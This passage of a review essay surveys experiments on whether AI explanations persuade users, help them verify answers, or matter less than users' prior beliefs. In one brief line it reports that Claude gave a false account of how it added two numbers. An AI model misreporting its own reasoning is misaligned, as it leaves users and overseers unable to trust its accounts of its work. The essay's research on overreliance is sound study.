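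Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, compared placebo and useful explanations for chess puzzles. The placebo was "This move is the most advantageous", which adds nothing when users already know that the program recommends the best move. The useful explanation said that the move forked the king and rook with a pawn. They argue that most explanations raise users' satisfaction whatever their quality, so showing that users prefer an explanation to none does not show that the explanation is good. Satisfaction also differs from acceptance, since a learner may like a hint without trusting it.

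Other experiments with poor explanations had the opposite result. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier with explanations that either made sense to a human or did not. People underestimated the classifier's accuracy when the explanations did not make sense. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had been winners or losers in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none.

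One way to reconcile these results is that readers are less likely to object to an empty reason than to a strange one. Shymanski and colleagues similarly say that their placebos, unlike some poor explanations, do not go against what users expect. If so, reasons persuade people only if they seem reasonable at a quick read, as a language model's usually do.

### When the AI is no better than the person

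By 2020, many researchers believed that experiments had shown explanations to be useful. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, re-examined this evidence and noticed that the AI had usually been much more accurate than the people it was helping. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Because the AI was so much more accurate, anything that made people agree with it more would have looked helpful.

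A short calculation shows why. Berger and colleagues express the accuracy of someone who takes advice on a yes-or-no question as a sum:

accuracy = share of cases where both are right + (share where only the person is right × rate of rejecting wrong advice) + (share where only the AI is right × rate of accepting right advice)

Suppose an explanation only persuades, so that both right and wrong advice win people over more often, by the same amount. The person gains in cases where only the AI was right and loses in cases where only the person was. Since the difference between those two shares is the same as the difference in overall accuracy,

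change in accuracy = rise in acceptance × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

With the hotel reviews, a 10-point rise in acceptance of the AI's advice would therefore improve people's score by 3.6 points even if they could not tell good advice from bad. The same rise would not improve their score if they and the AI were equally accurate.

Bansal and colleagues set up their study so that the AI and people were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the US law-school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the beer reviews, 84% of the book reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. People in a pilot study scored 87%, 85% and 67% on the same three tasks. About 100 people took part in each condition. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was, and some also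 saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer. For LSAT questions, it was an argument of up to two sentences. The researchers adapted the arguments for right answers from a preparation book and wrote the arguments for wrong answers themselves in the same style.

People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations produced no measurable further improvement. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighting for that answer. Results for the other two tasks were similar. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and law-school questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong.

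Bansal and colleagues overgeneralize when they say that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation "regardless of its correctness". On book reviews, the same kind of highlighting improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. They suggest that people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, and one reported giving up on the AI's advice after two mistakes.

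Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues coded a sample of participants' own accounts of how they had worked. Of those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them to test the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlighting to read faster. The researchers compare some of this behaviour to truth-default theory, the psychological theory that people assume a speaker is truthful unless something makes them suspicious.

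Because of the paper, formally published in 2021, a rise in human accuracy no longer counted as proof that explanations help people judge. Later work has partly supported its diagnosis. Guo and colleagues' re-analysis of the law-school data confirmed that people followed the AI too often, though this did little harm. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared interfaces that produced similar overall accuracy and found that people needed less evidence to reach a positive verdict when the AI recommended an answer. That study concerns recommendations rather than the reasons given for them.

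### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Bansal and colleagues wrote the law-school explanations by hand because they found no automated method that produced reasonable ones. Kim and colleagues studied the explanations that chatbots now give by default. They began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024. Each person thought aloud while answering a general factual question, a question about health or law, and a maths problem.

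ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 tasks, and people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13, and people still agreed with it in nine of those. They were slightly more confident when they agreed with a wrong answer (6.15 out of 7) than with a right one (5.97). They then repeated the tasks with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. Only three of 47 answers changed, but people became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in eight.

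Participants grew suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself. One reply included both the claim that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and the claim that each had hosted twice. Sources also helped participants notice errors. One person accepted an answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then checked the sources and realized that the answer used the wrong board size. Across both rounds, participants overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases.

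To test these impressions, Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment, committing to their design and analysis before collecting data. They showed 308 people answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Each person saw eight questions, one for each combination of a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Theta was right half the time. The researchers chose factual questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, and they did not tell participants how accurate they or Theta were.

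The percentages below are theirs. d′ (discrimination) and c (the acceptance threshold) are calculated from those percentages.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

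Discrimination starts below zero because intuition misleads on these questions, so the wrong answers looked more plausible than the right ones. Adding an explanation lowered the threshold by about 0.25 whether or not there were sources. It raised discrimination by 0.17 without sources and lowered it by 0.05 with them, but neither change differs reliably from zero, since each has a standard error of about 0.16. These results are close to what the persuasion view predicts.

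Sources had nearly the reverse effect. They improved discrimination by 0.49 without an explanation and 0.27 with one, but barely changed the threshold. Without an explanation, they raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 10 points.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source link. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, people who clicked found the right answer 37.0% of the time, and people who didn't click found it 24.2% of the time. When it gave a wrong answer without sources, people found the right answer 19.5% of the time. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful readers were more likely to do so. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or invented links might do harm by making an answer look better supported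 than it is.

The effect of contradictions is less certain. Kim and colleagues did not add contradictions deliberately, but three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain one. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not (p = 0.002). But there were only three such explanations, each for a different question, so the difference may have arisen because those three answers were harder to believe.

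Even so, about seven in ten readers accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, only slightly fewer than the 73% who accepted wrong answers with no explanation. Readers could have noticed the problem with Brazil by doing one rough division, and the low rate of disagreement suggests that many did not try.

### Answers in place of "I don't know"

All these experiments required people to give an answer, but outside a laboratory people can also say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test how having an AI available affects this choice. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong.

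In the first experiment, people could ask the live model the questions. The later experiments used the model's stored answers. People could choose whether to see the AI's answer in the second, third and fourth experiments, but the fifth displayed it automatically. In the last three experiments, some people earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer.

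| Share of "I don't know" responses | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 36% | 6% |
| Second | 44% | 3% |
| Third, no payment / payment | 17% / 21% | 1% / 2% |
| Fourth, no payment / payment | 32% / 41% | 2% / 8% |
| Fifth, no payment / payment | 35% / 39% | 1% / 7% |

When nothing depended on their answers, people were right 27.5% of the time without the AI and 9.2% of the time with it, so some people must have given up answers that they would have got right on their own. Average confidence, which only the third experiment measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale. People seem to have copied most of the AI's answers. By the researchers' marking key, one of the 18 stored answers was right (a green turtle) and another was partly right, so someone who copied them all would have scored between about 6 and 11%.

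Payment made people more careful. They asked for the AI's answer less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in the fourth experiment) and were right more often when they had access to it. Both this result and the failure of Langer's empty reason when the favour was large fit the idea that people are partly saving effort. But the stakes were tiny, and people with the AI still said "I don't know" far less often than people without it.

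These experiments test access to AI answers and do not isolate the effect of explanations. Some of the stored answers included supporting detail, such as the claim that a crocodile on a ship's bow suited a film's Egyptian setting, while others simply named a colour. Marcoccia and colleagues did not compare the two kinds, so answers without reasons might have had the same effect. Because the advice was almost never right, the results also cannot show whether people would have accepted right answers more readily than wrong ones.

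Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was unreliable, but the participants had no way of knowing that. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone used to such systems might reasonably expect a good answer, and could be following what Fok and Weld would call a sound strategy with a bad outcome. The participants' high confidence is harder to defend, because nothing on the screen justified it.

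### When persuasion does harm

An explanation that makes people accept more of an AI's answers is harmful only if it doesn't improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones enough to compensate, and the AI's errors are frequent or serious enough to matter. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, averaging over the conditions with and without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 percentage points and of wrong ones by about 7. Even with an AI that was right only half the time, this raised people's overall accuracy by about 1 point.

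If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, explanations would lead them to accept about eight more right answers in every hundred and less than one more wrong answer. Explanations would leave them worse off only if accepting a wrong answer did about 12 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

Persuasive explanations are less likely to help people who know more than the AI. Kim and colleagues chose questions on which their participants would do worse than a coin toss, so almost any AI could do better than the participants. A specialist who is right 95% of the time becomes less accurate if persuaded more often by a system that is right 90% of the time, unless the explanations also help the specialist spot the system's mistakes.

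Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure when the person's job is to catch errors. A hospital may require a doctor to approve an AI's diagnoses so that someone notices when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues worry that explanations could reassure such experts into going along with the AI. If so, the doctor and AI together might be right more often than before, even though the doctor caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

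People sometimes get better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. They did when Kim and colleagues added sources, and may have when Palod and colleagues showed them a reasoning trace instead of an answer alone. Explanations also made people better at rejecting wrong answers about book reviews, where they had the text in front of them and the AI's mistakes were easy to see. The case that explanations mainly persuade is strongest when the explanations are fluent and readers don't know the facts or look them up.

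## The view that explanations help readers who can check them

Persuasion explains the results least well in experiments where readers could check the answer against something, such as a linked source. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. Their standard of success is *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

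Suppose an explanation lets people tell perfectly whether the AI is right. They can then take its right answers and work out the rest themselves. If they do as well on the cases that the AI gets wrong as on the others,

accuracy = AI's accuracy + (1 − AI's accuracy) × person's accuracy

Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would still improve to 82% by using it, if its explanations let them check its answers. With an AI that was also 80% accurate, the same person would reach 96%. An explanation that only persuaded would add nothing with the more accurate AI and do harm with the less accurate one.

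### Answers and influences

Two explanations that look alike can differ greatly in what they let a reader check. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted article that gives his birthplace, which is all the reader needs to verify the answer. In another, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme. But the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, and the reader has to read the rest of the review to find this out, which the AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

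A list of influential features has the same weakness. At best it exposes a blatant mistake, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because an AI can be wrong for reasons that look sensible. It can also be right for bad reasons, and a reader who objects to them may reject a correct answer. A reader who rightly rejects an answer still has to solve the problem from scratch.

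On this view, whether an explanation is faithful hardly matters for a single decision. Claude gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, but anyone can still use that account to confirm the sum.

To support this view, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanations allowed verification. In the five that did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI and people alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is suspiciously neat, since Fok and Weld were sorting results that were already published, and some of their decisions look debatable. For example, they count written rationales as verifiable for trivia questions but not for law-school logic questions.

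Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation*, tested an explanation that people could check against the facts. In 2022 they gave 218 people the CVs of six applicants for a clerk's job, along with an AI's rating of each applicant's suitability. Three ratings were accurate, judged against the opinions of six graduate students in occupational psychology, and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, including grades and English skills, had raised or lowered the rating. For the ratings that were too low, the researchers also skewed the bars. One applicant had above-average grades and fluent English, yet the chart showed both lowering the rating.

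People who saw charts stayed closer to the inaccurate ratings than people who did not (p = .003), although Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the charts to help people spot the inaccurate ratings. The charts made little difference to how people treated accurate ratings. People with charts also felt that they understood the system better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale). The result on ratings needs repeating because it comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers ran after their planned test found no sign that charts helped people notice errors.

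It does count against a loose version of the checking view, which says that people will catch errors whenever they are able to check. The CV was on the same page as the chart, but to use it, participants had to do most of the assessment themselves. They had to look up five facts about the applicant, decide how much each should count and estimate a new rating.

### What a check is worth

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice that depends largely on the effort of checking. A reader can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. Accepting takes no effort but lets the AI's errors through, so people weigh the effort they would save against what they stand to lose. An explanation will therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.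 If working through the explanation is as hard as doing the task, people have no more reason to check than they would without it.

The trade-off is easy to put in numbers. A check saves, on average,

value of a check = AI's error rate × share of errors the check catches × cost of an error

Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, each error wastes 30 minutes of the reader's time, and a check catches 90% of errors. Checking then saves an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 30 = 5.4 minutes, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. An explanation that cuts the checking time from ten minutes to three will therefore lead a sensible reader to check when they otherwise wouldn't.

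If the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, checking saves an average of 1.35 minutes, which is less than either version of the check takes. A reader who skips it will accept every wrong answer, which counts as complete overreliance by the usual measure, but skipping it is still rational. The three-minute check becomes worthwhile again only if an error wastes more than about 67 minutes.

This calculation rests on three assumptions: checking never leads anyone to reject a right answer, readers know how often the AI is wrong, and the person deciding whether to check is the one harmed by a mistake. Chatbot users rarely know how often the AI is wrong, and when a doctor skips a three-minute check, the person harmed may be the patient.

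An explanation may shorten the check, but if it is fluent it may also persuade readers that the AI is more accurate than it is. A reader who believes the AI is wrong 10% of the time, when the true figure is 20%, will value the check at only 2.7 minutes and so skip even the three-minute version.

### Mazes

To test their account, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five maze experiments with a total of 731 people. Each maze had four exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the exit the AI had chosen, and when the AI was wrong, the path cut through a wall.

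The first experiment compared small, medium and large mazes (10, 25 and 50 squares across). In small mazes the path did not measurably change overreliance, as the researchers had predicted. They had expected it to help in medium mazes but could not confirm this. In large mazes it clearly reduced overreliance, and people chose the right exit more often, so they had not simply become warier of everything the AI suggested.

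This result refines Fok and Weld's rule. A path through a wall is conclusive evidence of an error in a small maze as well as a large one, but it changed people's decisions only when the maze was hard to solve unaided.

In the second experiment, people read the path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right") printed beside the maze. They overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. An explanation that was tedious to check was no use, but it didn't make people more accepting either, which is awkward for the idea that the mere presence of reasons persuades. (A list of directions is admittedly not much like a chatbot's prose.)

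The third experiment made the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible by turning the path blue once it had crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, with three AI errors each, but the result suggests that people don't go along with an AI when they can plainly see that it is wrong.

The fourth experiment varied the payment for each correct maze between 1 cent and 50 cents. People overrelied less at the higher rate, as expected if they skip checks to save effort. In the fifth, people could solve a maze with only the AI's answer and earn 100 credits, or also see an explanation and earn fewer. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. The path had not measurably reduced overreliance in medium mazes, so they may have wanted it for convenience.

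Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were perfect, in the sense that a wrong answer always came with a visible flaw, such as a path running through a wall of the maze. A chatbot's defence of a wrong answer has no such visible flaw. They also varied the size of the maze without measuring effort directly. They suggest that Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations because the review task was too easy and the law-school explanations were too complicated. Without a separate measure of effort, almost any disappointing result can be explained by saying that the task was too easy or the explanations too complicated.

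### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from language models on a visual task and a verbal task. Their participants were university students, mostly in science and engineering, who earned money for each correct answer.

In the visual puzzles, people saw a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing and chose the shape that completed the pattern. The 27 participants in the first experiment answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation.

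| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they also saw an explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. Some explanations were rationales from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and others were heatmaps showing which parts of the image most influenced a different model; the averages combine the two. With so few people, Cohen and colleagues could easily have missed a small benefit.

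They then gave ten puzzles each to 100 people, in five groups of 20. The AI was wrong on four of the ten. People who worked without it were right about a quarter of the time. The AI's answer alone raised accuracy to 53.5%, the answer with a heatmap to 55.0%, and the answer with a rationale to 57.0%. The fifth group saw the probability the AI assigned to each option and reached 60.5%, about the same as the AI.

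Cohen and colleagues also measured *recovery*, the share of the AI's errors where people rejected its answer and found the right one. Recovery was 16.2% with rationales and 37.5% with probabilities, but it did not differ significantly between the forms of AI support (p = .055). The rationales came from Claude and the probabilities from a specialized vision model. The groups also saw different puzzles, because the researchers picked each group's puzzles so that its model got exactly four wrong. One model's mistakes may have been easier to correct.

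Rationales worked far better on logic questions from the law-school admission test. Eighty people, again in groups of 20, answered ten of these questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was wrong on four.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Right AI answers followed | Recovery from AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
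| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations followed more of its right answers and recovered from more of its errors. Persuasion alone could not produce both effects. They also scored higher than the AI's own 60%, but nobody answered these questions without AI, so complementary performance remains unproven. The gain in accuracy is large and statistically clear, but the gain in recovery is less certain because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both, and one is probably a mistake. Each group made 80 decisions about wrong answers, so the 20-point difference in recovery has a standard error of roughly 7 or 8 points, before accounting for repeated decisions by the same 20 people.

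Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped with the logic questions but not the visual task because readers have to translate a verbal explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes and positions, whereas a logic question and its explanation are both text. That fits the maze experiments, where a highlighted path worked but written directions didn't. But the two tasks also differed in the model, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities (ChatGPT often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers), so the experiments can't separate these causes.

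Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to comment on each of the four possible answers in a sentence or two, and they showed participants the unedited result. Fok and Weld had predicted that covering every option would matter. They imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI must name the nearest one. If the AI draws only the path to the exit it chose, the reader can't tell whether another exit is nearer, so it helps more to draw the shortest path to all three. A reader who sees a reason for every answer can make a similar comparison, and may find the reason for a rejected answer more convincing. If so, the benefit came from what the explanations covered as much as from their fluency. An experiment that varied only the coverage could test this.

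Cohen and colleagues describe the puzzle result inconsistently. They write in the abstract that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from errors, but they say in the discussion that the differences in recovery were not significant and conclude that the best form of support depends on the task. The data support only the more cautious claim in the discussion. They also call trust and perceived clarity poor guides to performance in the abstract, but in both tasks the kind of support that people trusted most had the highest accuracy.

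### Evidence behind the explanation

A reader who wants to verify an explanation's summary of the evidence needs the evidence itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources improved discrimination even though most people never clicked one. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to reveal two passages of evidence on the same screen. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

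One group got no further explanation, another read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the two passages. The AI was wrong about half the claims. The percentages below are from Warren and colleagues, and d′ (discrimination) and c (the acceptance threshold) are calculated from those percentages.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ | c |
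|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

All three groups distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and the explanations made no significant difference. Participants couldn't have done this using the certainty score, because the researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts with high and low certainty. But they could read the evidence, which they said they used in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. Only three people never opened any of it.

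Explanations reduced how much of the evidence people read. Without one, 83% opened every piece, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. People who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations and less on the evidence. On the cost-benefit account, readers were using the explanation as a substitute that took less effort, and this seems to have done them little harm here. A summary that misrepresented the evidence might have done more harm, although some participants said they caught the AI's errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence.

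Every group could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without it. They might have recognized some false claims even without the evidence. Warren and colleagues also encouraged people to read the evidence by telling them it was reasonably reliable, keeping it on the page and leaving out the names of the sources. Some participants tried to guess at reliability from the writing and gave more credit to passages with statistics, which is a poor way to check a claim. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so it isn't a second confirmation.

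### When readers cannot check

Fok and Weld themselves believe that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. Some outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, depend partly on chance. Other answers can be checked, but only by someone who knows enough to recognize a solution. If AI systems increasingly work on problems that their users could not solve, users may be able to check fewer of the answers, and the checking view would be true but of little practical use.

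One reply is that a harder problem is not necessarily harder to check. Fok and Weld cite Laughlin and Ellis, who found in 1986 that a group solving maths problems or puzzles needed only one member with the right answer, as long as that person could demonstrate it to the rest. The others had to know enough to recognize the solution, but not to find it themselves. The maze experiments also suggest this, since the path helped in the mazes that were hardest to solve alone.

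A check can also help when it is partial. Fok and Weld expect that a path covering 90% of the way to the exit would still save enough effort to be useful, though they did not test this. In the earlier example, the AI is wrong 20% of the time and each error wastes 30 minutes. On average, a one-minute check that catches only half the errors would save three minutes, while a thorough ten-minute check would take longer than the six minutes it could save.

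But a partial check catches only the errors in the part it covers. Someone who confirmed every date in ChatGPT's Olympic answer would still not notice that it left out the 2024 Games. Readers need a full list of host cities to catch that omission, and they would look for one only if they suspected something was missing.

When readers can't check an answer, Fok and Weld advise relying on whichever has the better track record, the reader or the AI. But readers who know only the two track records can at best match the better of the two. To do better than either alone, they need some way to tell which answers are wrong.

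## The view that readers accept what matches their own judgement

The third view is that readers who can't check an AI's answer judge it largely by whether it agrees with what they already thought, and that the explanation has little effect. If so, they would accept advice that matches their prior view even when it is wrong, and good reasons would do little to make them accept advice that contradicts it.

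If this view is right, people are harder to mislead than the persuasion view suggests, but also harder to correct. The evidence below concerns questions of fact and professional judgement. Agreement on contested opinions raises a separate problem, because the AI has no right answer to give.

### Police officers and psychologists

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested the idea on 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose which of two locations to go to in each case to intercept the offender. A mock AI, based on a system the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the locations. Some officers skipped a case or two, leaving 294 decisions.

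Interviews with other officers had shown which location police would normally favour. Cash-machine robbers, for instance, usually escape by motorway in a fast car, so the location near the motorway matched professional judgement. The AI recommended one of the two locations at random and gave a reason about half the time. It justified the location near the motorway by saying that robbers often flee that way, and the other by saying that choosing it would stop them from escaping into the neighbouring town.

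Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

| AI's recommendation | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matched professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Agreement with professional judgement raised trust by an average of 0.38 points (p = 0.003). Reasons raised it by 0.13 points, which was not significant. The data are too imprecise to support Selten and colleagues' conclusion that what officers already know matters far more than explanations do. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of reasons runs from −0.13 to 0.40, which includes an effect as large as that of agreement. In the table, reasons appear to have helped with the unexpected recommendations, where they were most needed, but the study was too small to confirm this (p = 0.42).

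They also overstate the result when they write that officers "only trust" recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Officers' trust in unexpected recommendations without a reason was still above the midpoint of the scale. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were only modestly more likely to follow it. A 0.38-point difference in trust corresponds to about 10% higher odds of following the AI.

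Neither location was correct, so the experiment can't show whether officers were resisting bad advice or ignoring good advice. The researchers also inferred each officer's prior view from the interviews instead of asking for it.

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental-health professionals and psychology students descriptions of patients, along with a mock AI's assessment and triage recommendation (how urgently each patient needed care and of what kind). Participants trusted and accepted the AI more when it agreed with their own initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when it disagreed. This could be overconfidence, but clinicians who really do know more should overrule a machine more often.

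### Changing the answer and changing the explanation

The best evidence that the explanation adds little comes from *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022), which reports an experiment that varied the AI's prediction and its explanation separately. Participants guessed whether a person earned more or less than $50,000 a year. They saw the person's age and education, the AI's prediction, and a highlight on whichever of the two facts had supposedly influenced the prediction more.

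Every profile described either someone in their mid-twenties with a master's degree or someone in their late forties with only a middle-school education, so the older people were always the less educated ones. The researchers first asked participants what they believed about income. Of the 136 who could see that the two facts were age and education, 70 believed that income rises with both and that education matters more. They would therefore expect the young graduate to be the high earner.

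The table shows how often these 70 people agreed with the AI.

| AI's prediction | Education highlighted | Age highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| What they would expect | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| The opposite | 22.1% | 25.0% |

Chen and colleagues report that agreement with the AI was about 91% when it highlighted the fact that people thought more important, and 25% when it highlighted the other one. The AI's prediction was also reversed between those two conditions, so people who ignored the highlighting completely would have produced much the same gap. The researchers warn against reading it as an effect of the explanation. When the prediction stayed the same, highlighting the fact people thought less important lowered agreement only from 91% to 84% (p = 0.017).

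Reversing the prediction changed agreement by 59 to 69 percentage points, while moving the highlight changed it by 3 to 7. In the cases with 84% agreement, people agreed even though the explanation made very little sense. The AI predicted a high income for someone of about 25 with a master's degree and gave the person's age as the main reason.

The explanations only highlighted one of two facts, so they gave participants no new information. A chatbot's rationale can give readers new information, so this experiment probably understates the effect that reasons can have. The profiles were also invented, so no prediction was right or wrong.

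Another 106 people saw the same profiles with the labels removed, so education and age became "feature A" and "feature B". They agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% among everyone who saw the labels. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that people follow an AI more when they have no intuitions of their own. But the 54% was low because half the predictions were designed to be counterintuitive. The 70 people in the table agreed with 87% of the predictions they would expect, well above the 71% for people who saw no labels. Intuition made people more likely to accept the predictions they expected and less likely to accept the counterintuitive ones.

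This view may explain why the persuasion experiments seem to contradict the police study. Kim and colleagues chose factual questions that most people couldn't answer, and explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Police officers already have firm ideas about how robbers escape, so explanations change their judgement less.

### Why readers need prior views

Prior views can also help readers judge an AI's answers. Chen and colleagues offer a proof that an explanation cannot help anyone spot an AI's errors unless that person brings some knowledge of the task. They imagine an alien who understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic with an AI's help. If the AI highlights the word "basketball", the alien learns that the AI connects this string of characters with sport, but not whether the connection is sensible, so the alien can do no better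 than follow the AI.

Readers who know something about the task can ask whether the AI used relevant information and used it sensibly. For example, if they see that an AI predicted reoffending from a defendant's race, they can object that race should play no part. They can also object if it counted a good education as a sign of future crime, on the grounds that education is associated with less crime.

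These objections can be wrong when readers lack relevant knowledge. In one collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a real sign that a review was fake. The fake reviews were all about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of details such as the street. The word looks irrelevant to most readers, so they might reject a correct answer because of it.

The proof assumes that the explanation comes entirely from the model, and that the answer already uses all the information the model has. A rationale that links to a source can break the first assumption, since the source gives readers evidence from outside the model. Even then, readers need some knowledge to judge whether the source supports the answer. Getting people to set aside their prior views altogether would therefore also take away much of their ability to notice mistakes.

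### Stereotypes

Some prior views are prejudices. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for selective adherence, their term for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. Participants played members of a Dutch school board who could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's written evaluation and a predicted performance score out of 10. The score came from either an algorithm or human experts, and participants read that it was 95% accurate.

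The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two kinds of evidence always conflicted. In the first study, with 605 people, only 11.5% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% when it came from experts. About four in five dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. People did not automatically defer to the algorithm, even though it supposedly had an excellent record.

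The second study repeated this with 904 people and sometimes changed the lowest-scoring teacher's surname from a typical Dutch one to El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The third used the same design with 1,345 civil servants. The table covers only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second study and 1,203 in the third.

| Dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
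|---|---|---|
| Second study, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
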